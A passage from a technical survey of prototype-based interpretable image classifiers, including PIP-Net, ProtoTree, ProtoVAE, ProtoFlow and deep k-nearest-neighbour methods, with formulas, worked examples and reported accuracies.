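Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues tried to shorten both kinds of explanation in *PIP-Net* (2023). Their network doesn't store prototype vectors and compare patches with them. At every grid position the backbone puts out one number per prototype, and a softmax turns these numbers into shares that add up to one. A patch with a share of 0.95 for prototype 12 has at most 0.05 left for all the others. The network keeps each prototype's highest share anywhere in the image as a presence score s, and computes the total for class c as

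total = Σₖ w(c, k) × sₖ, with every weight w(c, k) ≥ 0

No weight in PIP-Net is negative, so a prototype can only add evidence for a class, without the hidden subtractions of ProtoPNet. Training also drives most of the weights to zero, partly by applying log(1 + v²) to a class total v. Raising v from 1 to 2 increases the result by 0.92, but raising it from 10 to 11 increases it by only 0.19, so more evidence adds little once the total is high.

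PIP-Net learns its prototypes before it learns any classes, by comparing two altered copies of the same photograph. The alignment loss, one of two losses given in *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025), takes the negative logarithm of the dot product of the two copies' prototype shares at each patch and adds up the results over the image. With only two prototypes, a patch with shares of (0.9, 0.1) in both copies has a loss of 0.20, and one with (0.5, 0.5) in both has a loss of 0.69. If the shares are (0.9, 0.1) in one copy and (0.1, 0.9) in the other, the loss is 1.71. Training therefore favours assigning each patch clearly to one prototype, and to the same prototype in both copies.

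On its own, this loss would be lowest if every patch in every image had the same prototype. The uniformity loss prevents this by heavily penalizing any prototype that no image in the current batch activates. Neither loss specifies parts such as beaks or wings. The alterations to the photographs determine which differences the network learns to ignore, and people will find the prototypes natural only if people would ignore the same differences.

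The number of PIP-Net's prototypes depends on the backbone and on how many keep a non-zero weight. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) describes a version for chest X-rays that has 768 prototypes with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) reports one mammography run that used only 48, of which 16 were relevant to the abnormalities marked in the data. BRAIxProtoPNet++, a descendant of ProtoPNet, had 135 relevant prototypes out of 400 in one run. About a third of the prototypes were relevant in both networks, so PIP-Net's smaller set was quicker to read but contained a similar share of irrelevant prototypes.

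Unlike ProtoPNet, PIP-Net is also meant to detect when it has no basis for a decision. If an image contains no relevant prototype, all of PIP-Net's class totals stay near zero, and the network "can abstain from decisions for unfamiliar data", according to AIX Group, a research group involved in its design.

The architecture allows the network to abstain but does not guarantee that it will. The shares at each position always add up to one, so even a patch of an unfamiliar object, such as a teapot, must be assigned to one or more prototypes. The class totals stay low only if the network spreads the patch thinly over many prototypes or assigns it to one with no class weight. Training on familiar images does not directly encourage either.

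Baniecki and Biecek could not reproduce PIP-Net's reported ability to detect unfamiliar images. They trained PIP-Nets with three backbones on photographs of skin lesions and on bone X-rays, then showed them the bird photographs from CUB. On average, the models accepted about 65% of the birds as the kind of data they were trained on, even under thresholds more favourable than the proposed 95%, and they never abstained. Each model had only two classes, so a PIP-Net for 200 bird species might behave differently. But bird photographs are very different from X-rays, and a medical system that accepts them cannot rely on abstention as a safeguard. Baniecki and Biecek also planted backdoors in PIP-Nets.

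### Class hierarchies and decision trees

Asking questions in sequence can also shorten explanations, because one answer can make many other questions unnecessary. Rymarczyk and colleagues describe HPnet, a 2019 design that Rudin co-developed, as classifying an image at every level of a predefined taxonomy. For birds, this could mean separating songbirds from seabirds, then sparrows from warblers, and then one sparrow from another. A user could accept that a bird is a sparrow and question only the species. However, someone has to supply the taxonomy, and birds that look alike are not always closely related.

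Nauta and colleagues avoid this requirement with ProtoTree, which learns a binary decision tree from species labels alone. Each internal node contains one prototype, and the closest patch in the image determines how much of the image goes to the right:

share to the right = exp(−distance), share to the left = 1 − exp(−distance)

The distance here is not squared. A perfect match sends everything to the right, and a distance of about 0.69 sends half each way. This routing is soft, so part of every image reaches every leaf. Each leaf holds a probability for every species, and the tree averages these probabilities, weighted by how much of the image reached each leaf.

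Take a tree with three nodes and a photograph of a scarlet tanager, a red bird with black wings. The root holds a red chest, and the closest patch is at a distance of 0.1, so 90% of the image goes right. The node there holds a black wing at a distance of 0.2, which sends 82% of what arrives to the right. The node on the left of the root holds a yellow belly at a distance of 2, and only 14% of what arrives there goes right. With invented probabilities for the leaves, the calculation runs as follows:

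| Leaf | Share of the image | Probability of scarlet tanager in the leaf | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red chest, black wing | 0.741 | 0.90 | 0.667 |
| Red chest, no black wing | 0.164 | 0.10 | 0.016 |
| No red chest, yellow belly | 0.013 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| No red chest, no yellow belly | 0.082 | 0.05 | 0.004 |

The tree gives the scarlet tanager a probability of about 69%. Nearly all of that probability comes from one leaf, so a user can reasonably read the decision as "red chest, black wing, therefore scarlet tanager".

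Gradient descent adjusts the backbone and the prototypes, but Nauta and colleagues found that it worked less well for the leaves, so they keep a running tally in each leaf instead. Each training image adds to a leaf's tally for the image's true species in proportion to how much that leaf contributed to the species' predicted probability. In the example, the first leaf supplied 0.667 of the 0.687, so the image adds 0.97 to its tally for scarlet tanager.

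A tree of height h starts with 2ʰ leaves and 2ʰ − 1 prototypes, many of which are useless. After training, the program removes leaves whose highest probability is barely above chance (0.005 for 200 species). If this removes every leaf below a node, the program also removes that subtree's prototypes and the parent node, which no longer separates anything. It then projects each remaining prototype onto the nearest patch, which may come from a training image of any species.

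About 200 prototypes remain for CUB, and an image passes about eight of them on its way to a leaf. A binary tree with 202 prototypes has 203 leaves, roughly one per species, and a balanced tree of that size is between seven and eight levels deep. ProtoTree is therefore about as small as a binary tree can be if every species needs its own leaf.

The count of eight nodes applies to a single path, but the soft tree uses all its leaves. If each node on the main path sent 90% of the image along that path, only 43% would reach the final leaf after eight nodes. The other 57% would go to other leaves, and a user following the path would not see their influence. Nauta and colleagues answer that a trained tree can be converted to a hard one without losing accuracy. The image then follows a single path, which shows the user the whole decision. In the small example, following the larger share at each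 node leads to the first leaf, which gives the tanager 90% instead of the soft tree's 69%.

A ProtoTree explanation may include the absence of features, which Nauta and colleagues consider an advantage. They compare ProtoTree to the game "Guess Who?", in which players narrow down a set of faces by asking yes-or-no questions, and say that negative answers help to reduce the number of prototypes. In one of their examples, a red chest, a black wing and the absence of a black stripe near the eye identify a scarlet tanager. The absence is easy to understand here because the other two features have already narrowed the choice.

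Rymarczyk and colleagues object that a path can consist entirely of absent prototypes. The tree might classify a bird as a sparrow because it has no red feathers, no long beak and no wide wings, which is also true of many other species. They argue that people can reason this way when there are few features and categories, but that it becomes slow when there are many and increases the risk of misclassifying something new. An absence is also hard to check on the photograph. The tree can show the patch closest to the missing prototype, but that patch is by definition a poor match, and the user has to judge whether it is poor enough to count the prototype as absent.

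In the ProtoPool comparison, ProtoTree reached 82.2% accuracy on birds, against 85.5% for ProtoPool with the same pretrained backbone. Combining five trees raised ProtoTree's accuracy to 87.2%, but a user would then have to follow about 40 prototypes instead of eight, and the trees could disagree.

### Prototypes that collapse onto one feature

Sharing removes duplicates between species, but the ten prototypes of a single species also often converge on one part, such as a wing. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* attributes this to neural collapse, an effect in the last phase of training in which the vectors of each class gather around their average as the classifier reduces its cross-entropy towards zero. If every patch of a woodpecker had the same vector, the best position for all ten woodpecker prototypes would be at that vector.

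The paper calls this outcome "a geometric inevitability", which is too strong. If all the patches had the same vector, ProtoPNet's heatmaps would be uniform, and they are not, because real networks stop well short of complete collapse. Neural collapse may still explain why prototypes tend to become similar and why penalties in the loss only partly prevent this.

The proposed remedy, Adaptive Manifold Prototypes (AMP), prevents the prototypes of a class from coinciding by requiring each one to have length 1 and to be at right angles to the others in its class. With two numbers per vector, (1, 0) and (0, 1) would be allowed, but (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.44) would not. The set of all allowed arrangements is called a Stiefel manifold, and the program moves the prototypes back onto it after every training step.

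AMP multiplies a patch vector f by each prototype u and adds up the squares for the class:

total = Σₖ σₖ × max (uₖ · f)², where the maximum is over all patches of the image

Each σ measures how much its prototype matters. At each step, training subtracts a small amount from every σ and sets any that would become negative to zero. Each species starts with ten prototypes, but after training most bird photographs activate three, and most car photographs four. With a ResNet-50 backbone pretrained on iNaturalist, AMP identified 88.4% of the birds. This fell to 85.2% without the right-angle constraint, but only to 87.9% without pruning. Fifty people rated its explanations as more diverse, sufficient and concise than those of ProtoPNet and TesNet.

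Prototypes can be orthogonal and still show the same part of a bird. When the σ values are equal, rotating a class's prototypes together does not change how much of a patch vector they jointly capture, so the classification loss does little to separate head from wing. AMP therefore adds penalties for spread-out and overlapping heatmaps. Another problem is that the squares in the formula give a patch pointing in exactly the opposite direction from a prototype the same score as a perfect match.

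AMP also weakens the connection between a prototype and its picture. Projection would generally destroy the right angles, so AMP keeps its own vectors and shows the training patch that responds most strongly to each one. PIP-Net also skips projection and shows the patches that activate each prototype most. In both cases, the picture is an example of what the prototype responds to, but the network does not compare the input image with it.

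Lin tries to prevent redundancy in a different way with Diversity-Aware Prototype Learning (DAPL). The network has ten attention heads, each of which combines information from the whole image using its own learned weights. Every species has one prototype per head, which is compared only with that head's output. The idea is that heads tend to specialise, so their prototypes will too. Two heads could still learn the same feature, which may be why DAPL also includes a loss that pushes them apart. Another loss uses a mask of the bird to discourage matches on the background.

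DAPL makes the explanation more varied but not smaller, since it still has 2,000 prototypes. Lin measures variety with a diversity score between 0 and 1, which falls when prototypes overlap or crowd onto a few body parts. ProtoPNet scores 0.152, and DAPL scores 0.277 without the background loss and 0.427 with it. More than half of the improvement came from the background loss, which gives the network information about where the bird is. In Lin's example of an American goldfinch, five of ProtoPNet's ten prototypes lay on the background and two or three (the paper gives both numbers) lay on the same part of the wing.

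Lin also reports 81.7% accuracy for DAPL and 76.1% for ProtoPNet, both with DenseNet-161. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* reports 83.3% for ProtoPNet with the same backbone, but it used larger images, cropped to the bird, so its figure is not directly comparable with Lin's. The gap does show that Lin's improvement over ProtoPNet depends on how well the older network was trained.

### Whether fewer prototypes become more ambiguous

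The designs reduce different numbers, as their figures for bird species show:

| Design | Prototypes in the whole model | Prototypes behind one decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoPNet | 2,000 before pruning | 10 for the species, 2,000 in the full calculation |
| ProtoPShare | 400 to 1,000, depending on the backbone | Up to 10 for the species |
| ProtoPool | 202 | Up to 10 for the species |
| ProtoTree | About 200 | About 8 along one path |
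| AMP | 2,000 before removal | Usually 3 |
| DAPL | 2,000 | 10 for the species |

A smaller pool means that each prototype has to serve more species. In principle, eight yes-or-no features are enough to tell 200 species apart, since they allow 256 combinations, but each feature would have to be present in at least 72 species and absent from at least 72 others. A feature that common can still be clear, such as "yellow feathers", but a prototype becomes ambiguous when it responds to several things that people would regard as different.

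Sharing can cause this, because the network needs fewer vectors when one can represent two features. One ProtoPool prototype appears to represent a convex tailgate and belongs to nine car models. Most are luxury cars, but one is the Fiat 500, and it is hard to tell from the pictures whether the network found the same shape there or something else. Projection makes this harder to judge because it ties a shared prototype to one training image. A user who asks about a warbler may see a patch from another species and have to guess what the two have in common.

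Elhadri and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing the number of prototypes. A very small number is easier to interpret, but a larger number lets the network learn more meaningful prototypes, and nobody knows how to find the best number. They show ProtoPool prototypes for a brown thrasher that are ambiguous as single patches. Displaying several patches for each prototype makes the pattern clearer, but users must still work out what the patches have in common.

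Some evidence favours smaller sets of prototypes. Lin measures how well prototypes cover the annotated parts of a bird and nothing else, and ProtoPShare scores 0.594 against 0.443 for ProtoPNet. Merging may have removed some useless prototypes. The mammography study also found that PIP-Net's smaller set was less repetitive. Ten of its 16 relevant prototypes represented different categories of abnormality, compared with 33 of 135 for BRAIxProtoPNet++. But a prototype can fall on a body part in every photograph and still respond to the beak in one and the foot in another. Purity, the share of a prototype's patches that show the same part, tests for this ambiguity more directly.

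*PIP-Net* criticises earlier networks for prototypes that refer to different real-world concepts, and its training was meant to solve this problem. According to *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), users still often find PIP-Net prototypes that don't represent a clear concept. A short list of such prototypes is quick to read, but the user has to guess what each one means.

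## Prototypes that can be decoded into images

Users have to guess what a ProtoPNet or PIP-Net prototype means partly because it is illustrated with an example from a training photograph, which shows details that the prototype vector does not record. Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues point out in *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That* (2024) that a backbone can also give very different images the same vector, so the displayed image may be misleading. Supporters of decodable prototypes therefore want the network to decode the vector itself into an image. Such an image could show that a car prototype has no particular colour, which a photograph of a car could not.

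*ProtoVAE* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2022) counts a model as transparent only if people can view its concepts in the same form as its inputs. The paper gives an example from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs that often show several digits, only one of which is the label. ProtoPNet takes its prototypes from training images, so they show several digits, while the images decoded from ProtoVAE's prototypes show only the labelled one.

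### An autoencoder with a prototype layer

The network that Li and colleagues built before ProtoPNet contains an autoencoder. Its encoder f compresses an image into a short vector, and its decoder g rebuilds the image from that vector. For handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, the encoder turns 784 pixel values into 40 numbers. The 15 prototypes are also vectors of 40 numbers, so the decoder can turn them into images too. A prototype layer computes the squared distance between the encoded image and each prototype, and the last layer multiplies these distances by learned weights and adds them up to get a score for each class.

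Training minimises four terms together:

loss = CrsEnt + λR + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂

R = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖g(f(xᵢ)) − xᵢ‖², over the n training images

R₁ = (1/m) Σⱼ minᵢ ‖pⱼ − f(xᵢ)‖², over the m prototypes

R₂ = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ ‖f(xᵢ) − pⱼ‖², over the n training images

CrsEnt is the usual penalty for wrong labels, and R measures how badly the decoder rebuilds the training images. R₁ pulls each prototype towards some encoded training image, because the decoder is trained only on such vectors and may produce nonsense from others. R₂ pulls every encoded image towards some prototype, much like ProtoPNet's cluster cost but without regard to class.

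R₁ would not be enough on its own. Suppose three images have encodings of 0, 0.1 and 3 on a line, and two prototypes sit at 0 and 0.1. R₁ is zero, although neither prototype represents the third image. R₂ is 2.8, so training would move a prototype towards that image. In an experiment on cars, Li and colleagues found that the decoded prototypes stopped looking like real images when R₁ was removed, and that some prototypes became similar to each other when R₂ was removed.

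On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, the network labelled 99.22% of the test images correctly. A similar network without the prototype layer reached 99.24%, and an ordinary convolutional network 99.23%. The decoder worked well, with an average squared error of about 0.005 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the decoded prototypes look like sharp handwritten digits. Three are sixes with different loops and angles, and two are threes with different curves.

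Even when prototypes can be decoded into images, a user also needs the weights to interpret them. The layer multiplies distances rather than similarities, so a large negative weight ties a prototype to a class. The prototype that looks like an 8 has a weight of −20.45 for that class. This lowers an image's score for 8 by about 2 points at a squared distance of 0.1 and about 20 points at a squared distance of 1. Another prototype looks like a 2, but its weight for 2 is only −2.69, compared with −4.82 for 7 and −4.14 for 8. Li and colleagues suggest that the three classes share it, since it would resemble a 7 without its tail and an 8 with its ends joined. A user who saw only the decoded image would probably take it as evidence for a 2.

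In the car experiment, the network had to classify computer-rendered images of 64 by 64 pixels into 11 viewing angles. It reached 93.5% accuracy, against 94.2% for a version without the interpretable parts, a difference of one image in the test set of 154. The decoded cars all have the same average colour, and Li and colleagues conclude from this that colour is unimportant to how the network classifies the angle. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, the network reached 89.95% accuracy. The decoded images lacked details such as stripes and collars, and Li and colleagues conclude that these details matter less than the outline.

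These conclusions are plausible, but a decoded image may lack detail for other reasons. A prototype in the middle of a cluster of red, blue and white cars may decode to an average colour even if colour affects the distances. The reconstruction term rewards the encoder for recording colour, because the decoder needs it to rebuild each car. A weak decoder could also omit stripes that the prototype vector records.

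Natural photographs are much harder for the decoder to reproduce because it has to recreate backgrounds, lighting and poses. ProtoPNet omits the decoder because it produces unrealistic versions of such images. Chen and colleagues add that leaving it out made the network easier to train and improved both its explanations and its accuracy.

### ProtoVAE and the limits of its decoder

ProtoVAE returns to using a decoder, as part of a variational autoencoder whose encoder gives each image a mean μ and a spread σ instead of a single vector. The network samples a vector z from this distribution, decodes z into an image, and compares z with the prototypes using ProtoPNet's similarity formula. A linear layer turns the similarities into class totals. As in the network by Li and colleagues, each prototype represents a whole image.

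The loss adds three parts, for classification, diversity and the autoencoder. The autoencoder part contains the reconstruction error and a penalty for encodings that stray from the prototypes of their class. For one coordinate of the vector and a prototype at φ, the penalty is

½ × ((μ − φ)² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

The penalty is zero when the encoding is centred on the prototype with a spread of 1, and rises to 2 when the centre is two units away. The network weights the penalties by similarity. If an image has similarities of 3 and 1 to the two prototypes of its class, the penalty for the first gets 75% of the weight and the penalty for the second gets 25%. The penalties fill the region around each prototype with encoded images, so the decoder is trained on points there. Without them, accuracy on MNIST fell from 99.4% to 58.8%, and the decoded images became poor.

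The diversity part tries to keep a class's prototypes from collapsing onto one point:

L = Σₖ ‖Φₖᵀ Φₖ − I‖²

The columns of Φₖ are the prototypes of class k after subtracting their average. The penalty is small when these columns have length close to 1 and are nearly at right angles to each other. It can never reach zero, because the columns add up to zero and so cannot all be at right angles. ProtoVAE therefore encourages diverse prototypes but does not guarantee them. On MNIST, removing the penalty let the prototypes collapse to the centre of their class, though accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

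Gautam and colleagues compared ProtoVAE with ProtoPNet and with an ordinary classifier, all on the same small backbones:

| Dataset | Ordinary classifier | ProtoPNet | ProtoVAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.2% | 94.7% | 99.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 91.5% | 85.4% | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | 83.9% | 67.8% | 84.6% |
| QuickDraw (sketches, ten classes) | 86.7% | 58.7% | 87.5% |
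| SVHN (house numbers) | 92.3% | 88.6% | 92.2% |

The paper says that ProtoVAE beats the ordinary classifier on all five datasets, but on SVHN it was 0.1 points behind, well within the variation between runs. Its lead over ProtoPNet is less certain than the table suggests. Carmichael and colleagues cite 84.9% for ProtoPNet on CIFAR-10, about the same as ProtoVAE's result. The comparison also leaves out CUB, the dataset for which ProtoPNet was designed.

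The drawings are clear for digits and clothes but blurry for CIFAR-10. Gautam and colleagues see the blur as a sign that a prototype represents the average of part of a class, such as white dogs on dark backgrounds. They acknowledge that these explanations "can only be as good as the decoder". With three prototypes per class, they found the automobile prototypes hard to recognise as cars, and they needed 20 to show cars facing different ways. Giving the reconstruction error more weight also sharpens the drawings, but may reduce accuracy somewhat. An SVHN model with ten times the usual weight reached 91.2%, compared with 92.2% for the standard version on the same larger backbone.

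At a higher resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, ProtoVAE distinguished men from women in photographs of celebrities with 98.2% accuracy. This test is easier than CUB because it has only two classes and faces vary less in layout than photographs of wild birds. The decoded prototypes were faces with blurred contours but clearly different hair, ages and expressions. One of the male prototypes lay among the encodings of women. Gautam and colleagues think it may help to classify men with long hair, a role they could not have inferred from the decoded image alone.

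### An exact inverse

An encoder that compresses 784 numbers into 40 must give some different images the same vector, so no decoder can recover every image. Carmichael and colleagues avoid this loss in ProtoFlow by using a normalizing flow, a chain of steps that each have an exact inverse. For example, x = (z − 1)/2 reverses the step z = 2x + 1. Running the chain backwards turns any latent vector into an image without a separately trained decoder.

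ProtoFlow represents each prototype as a Gaussian distribution, a bell-shaped cloud with a centre μ and a spread Σ, instead of a single point. Each class has ten of these. The probability of class c for an image x is

P(c | x) = Sc / Σₖ Sₖ, where Sc = Σⱼ w(c, j) × N(f(x); μ(c, j), Σ(c, j))

N is the height of a Gaussian at the image's latent vector, and w is that Gaussian's learned weight within its class. If there were only two classes, with weighted sums of 0.03 and 0.01, the first would get a probability of 75%. An additional penalty discourages the Gaussians of a class from overlapping. Even so, Carmichael and colleagues could remove about 90% of the prototypes from a model for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and lose less than 0.2 points of accuracy.

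The mapping guarantees that an image computed from a latent vector is the exact counterpart of that vector, not a decoder's approximation. But the flow used here, DenseFlow, adds random noise to the vectors, so the same photograph can produce a different vector each time. At test time, the method averages over 100 such samples.

An image decoded exactly from a prototype can still mislead. One of ProtoFlow's training penalties encourages the same prediction for two altered copies of an image. With this penalty, the centres of the prototype distributions decoded to recognisable images, but points sampled from elsewhere in the distributions decoded to noise. Without it, the centres decoded to blurry, uninformative images, while the sampled points decoded to images that looked like real members of the class. The encoded photographs lay farther from the centres when the penalty was used.

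Geometry helps explain why a centre can be so unrepresentative. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. In a space with that many dimensions, almost all points drawn from a Gaussian with a spread of 1 in every direction lie about 55 units from its centre. The picture of the centre therefore shows a point that may have hardly any real inputs near it. Carmichael and colleagues take this as an argument for showing samples. For models trained with the penalty, however, they sample only near the centre, which hides the noise.

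ProtoFlow's accuracy was 99.36% on MNIST, 91.54% on CIFAR-10 and 69.80% on CIFAR-100. It was lower on more detailed images, at 59.80% for 102 flower species and 53.58% for breeds of cats and dogs. On cropped bird photographs from CUB it was 50.58%, against 76.42% for a ProtoPNet that Carmichael and colleagues trained for comparison. Some of this gap comes from resolution, because the available pretrained flows accept at most 64 by 64 pixels and ProtoPNet received about twelve times as many. The abstract's claim of accuracy comparable to existing prototype networks holds for CIFAR-10 but not for birds.

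Larger invertible classifiers may not solve the problem soon. Carmichael and colleagues tried to reproduce the ImageNet results of one such classifier, IB-INN, and came close to the reported accuracy only with a setting that destroys its ability to generate images.

### Why a drawing does not explain a match

Suppose a latent space had only two coordinates, one for colour and one for shape, and a blue jay prototype lay at (0, 0). A bird with the right colour but the wrong shape might lie at (0, 2), and one with the right shape but the wrong colour at (2, 0). Both are at a squared distance of 4 from the prototype, so they get the same score, and the network would show the same drawing beside each. Even if the drawing were perfect, the user could not tell from it that colour produced one match and shape the other. Real latent coordinates are even harder to interpret, because they need not correspond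 to properties that people can name.

Carmichael and colleagues also use the blue jay, asking whether its prototype stands for the colour, shape or texture of the feathers. They argue that a single point cannot answer this but a distribution might. If samples from a prototype vary in colour but keep the same shape, colour presumably matters less to the match. That would be useful evidence of what the prototype allows, but it would not show which feature decided between two species. For example, a shape shared by every bird in the dataset would stay constant in the samples but would not help separate the classes.

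ProtoFlow also gives high scores to inputs that resemble none of its decoded prototypes. In one test, Carmichael and colleagues started with an image of random noise and gradually restored the pixels of a real photograph. The noise had a high likelihood under the prototypes, and this likelihood fell quickly when they restored the pixels in random order. To show which regions matter, they paste small patches of the input into an average of all the training images and measure the likelihood each time. They describe this method as approximate and post hoc, so the explanation by parts is not exact, although the model's inverse is. ProtoVAE's relevance maps likewise show where an input matches a prototype but not which property of that region matched.

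Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, alter the hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture of an image and measure how far its similarity to a prototype falls. If shifting the hue lowered a score from 5 to 2 and smoothing the texture lowered it from 5 to 4.8, hue would have an importance of 3 and texture of 0.2. They applied the method to ProtoPNet, but it needs only a similarity score, so it would also work for decodable prototypes. For instance, recolouring the cars in the experiment by Li and colleagues would show whether colour affected the distances.

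In one example, ProtoPNet matched a prototype of a spotted catbird to a patch of a different colour from another species. The scores suggested that the prototype stood for texture, contrast and shape, which fits the bird's dotted plumage, although a person might expect it to stand for something green. The alterations are not perfectly separate, since warping a bird's shape also disturbs its feather pattern. Still, changing the input and observing the effect on the score tests which features matter, a question that a drawing leaves open.

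### Stronger generative models

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, produce much sharper pictures than early autoencoders. Recent work uses them to find which features matter to a classifier. *DiffEx* (2025) builds a latent space that includes the classifier's score, trains the model so that generated images keep that score, then looks for directions that each change one interpretable attribute. *DifCluE* (2025) finds clusters within each class and uses them to generate several different counterfactuals, which are images altered to change the classifier's decision. Both methods explain a classifier from outside, so they lose an advantage of prototype networks, whose prototypes take part in the decision.

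A sharper picture may also be no more faithful to the prototype. The autoencoder in *DifCluE* stores the main features of an image in one code and the remaining random variation in another. If a prototype specified only the first code, the generator would have to add the remaining details, and a user might mistake an added stripe for part of the prototype. Showing several pictures of the same prototype would help, because the added details would vary between them.

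*Prototype-Guided Diffusion* (2025) trains prototypes together with a diffusion model, but uses them to guide image generation rather than to classify images. *ProDG* (2026) generates prototypes to explain an existing model without access to its data, which again makes the explanation post-hoc. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) lists four classifiers with built-in prototypes that represent them as Gaussians, as ProtoFlow does. According to Carmichael and colleagues, one of these, MGProto, still shows training images because it projects the centre of each Gaussian onto the data.

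*ProtoSemImage* (2026) removes the need to decode a prototype before viewing it. The network turns documents into coloured images and compares them with learned prototypes, which are images in the same format. The images preserve the order of a document's contents, which an average vector would lose. But a person cannot read a document from patches of colour, so a second component decodes each prototype into likely words, and users still depend on the quality of this decoder to understand the text.

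## Nearest neighbours as explanations

A k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) classifier compares each input with its training images directly, so it needs no learned prototypes or decoder. It stores the latent vector and label of every training image, finds the k stored vectors closest to the input's vector, and predicts the most common label among them. The training images corresponding to those k vectors serve as the explanation.

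Supporters of kNN classifiers like that they keep every training photograph separate, even though the backbone compresses each one into a single vector. ProtoPNet reduces about 30 photographs of a bird species to ten prototypes, which may leave out a plumage that only two of the photographs show. A kNN classifier keeps both, and they can help identify the next bird with that plumage. Users can also delete a mislabelled photograph, or add a new species by storing a few pictures of it, without retraining the model. *Towards flexible perception with visual memory* (Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues, 2024) connects this design to exemplar theory in psychology, which holds that people recognise objects by comparing them with remembered examples.

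### Neighbours at every layer

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, look for neighbours in every layer of a network instead of only the last. Their method, DkNN, starts from a network that someone has already trained. For each layer, it finds the k training images whose outputs have the highest cosine similarity to the input's output, meaning that the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. It then counts how many neighbours disagree with each possible label j. This count is the nonconformity:

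α(x, j) = number of neighbours of x, over all layers, whose label is not j

To judge whether a count is high, DkNN uses a calibration set of labelled images that played no part in training. It computes each calibration image's nonconformity for its true label, and then

p(j) = share of calibration images with a nonconformity of at least α(x, j)

DkNN predicts the label with the highest p. That highest value is the prediction's credibility, and 1 minus the second-highest value is its confidence.

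Suppose a network has three layers, DkNN takes five neighbours from each, and the input is a handwritten digit:

| Layer | Labels of the neighbours | Not 4 | Not 9 | Not 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4, 4, 9, 9, 7 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4, 4, 4, 9, 9 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 9 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Nonconformity | | 6 | 10 | 14 |

If ten calibration images have nonconformities of 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 11, three are 6 or more, one is 10 or more and none is 14 or more. The values of p are therefore 0.3 for a 4, 0.1 for a 9 and 0 for a 7. DkNN predicts a 4 with a confidence of 0.9 and a credibility of 0.3. The confidence is high because the other labels have little support. The credibility is low because most calibration images had more support for their true label than this digit has for a 4. A credibility of 0.3 does not mean that the prediction has a 30% chance of being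 right.

With 75 neighbours per layer, DkNN's accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the original network's on handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs. DkNN's credibility scores also fell on unfamiliar inputs. When Papernot and McDaniel showed the digit classifier pictures of letters, the network's softmax probability for its chosen digit averaged 33%, while DkNN's credibility averaged 6%. However, probability and credibility are on different scales, and some ordinary digits also get low credibility.

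DkNN also seemed to resist images altered to fool the network. Under one standard attack on MNIST, it labelled 94.4% of the altered digits correctly, against 0.7% for the network alone. But in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) designed an attack for DkNN that cut its accuracy to 17.44%. Rejecting every input with a credibility below 0.1 would have missed 28% of the altered digits and lowered accuracy on unaltered ones from 98.83% to 91.15%.

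### Neighbours that decide and neighbours that illustrate

In DkNN, the neighbours' labels determine the prediction, but in Papernot and McDaniel's best-known example, the prediction comes from a standard ImageNet classifier. It labels a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". Papernot and McDaniel retrieved the ten closest training images from that class. Seven showed black players and three white players, and many had a ball in the air. Earlier researchers had connected the error to skin colour, but Papernot and McDaniel suspected that the ball mattered too. When they cropped it out, the prediction changed to "racket", and the new neighbours were white tennis players on green backgrounds, often dressed in white like Obama.

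The classifier had made both predictions without using these neighbours. They suggested a hypothesis, which cropping the input then tested. Deleting the retrieved images from the store and rerunning the classifier shows whether neighbours contribute to a prediction or only illustrate it. If the classifier counts their votes, the totals change by a known amount. Otherwise, the prediction stays the same and only the pictures shown to the user change.

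Some recent systems fall in between. *Instruction Distillation* (2026) retrieves the training images most similar to the input and gives them to a model as worked examples. Deleting these images could change the answer, but the answer is not a vote among them, so a user cannot work out how much each one contributed.

### Re-ranking images by matching patches

A kNN classifier that compares whole images can mislabel a photograph because of its background. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, show a photograph of an ibex against a cloudy sky that kNN labels "parachute" because the nearest training images are parachutes against similar skies. Their two classifiers use kNN to shortlist 50 training images, re-rank these by how well their patches match the input's, and classify the input by a vote among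 the top 20.

EMD-Corr divides each image into 49 patches and compares two images by the earth mover's distance between their patches. This treats one image's patches as piles of earth and the other's as holes, and finds the way to fill the holes that takes the least work. Only the five pairs of patches with the most earth moved between them count towards the ranking. CHM-Corr first uses a separate network to match each of the input's patches to one in the training image. It then drops the patches that seem unimportant and adds up the cosine similarities of the five best remaining pairs. Users of either classifier see up to five training images from the predicted class, with boxes around the five matching patches in each.

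All four classifiers in the comparison use ResNet-50 features:

| Test images | ResNet-50 | kNN | EMD-Corr | CHM-Corr |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 74.77% | 74.93% | 74.40% |
| Artworks and other renditions | 36.17% | 36.18% | 37.75% | 37.62% |
| Sketches | 24.09% | 24.72% | 25.36% | 25.61% |
| Images altered to fool classifiers | 5.93% | 7.59% | 8.16% | 8.10% |
| Images with a patch meant to produce the label "toaster" | 55.04% | 59.30% | 59.43% | 59.86% |
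| CUB | 85.83% | 85.46% | 84.98% | 83.27% |

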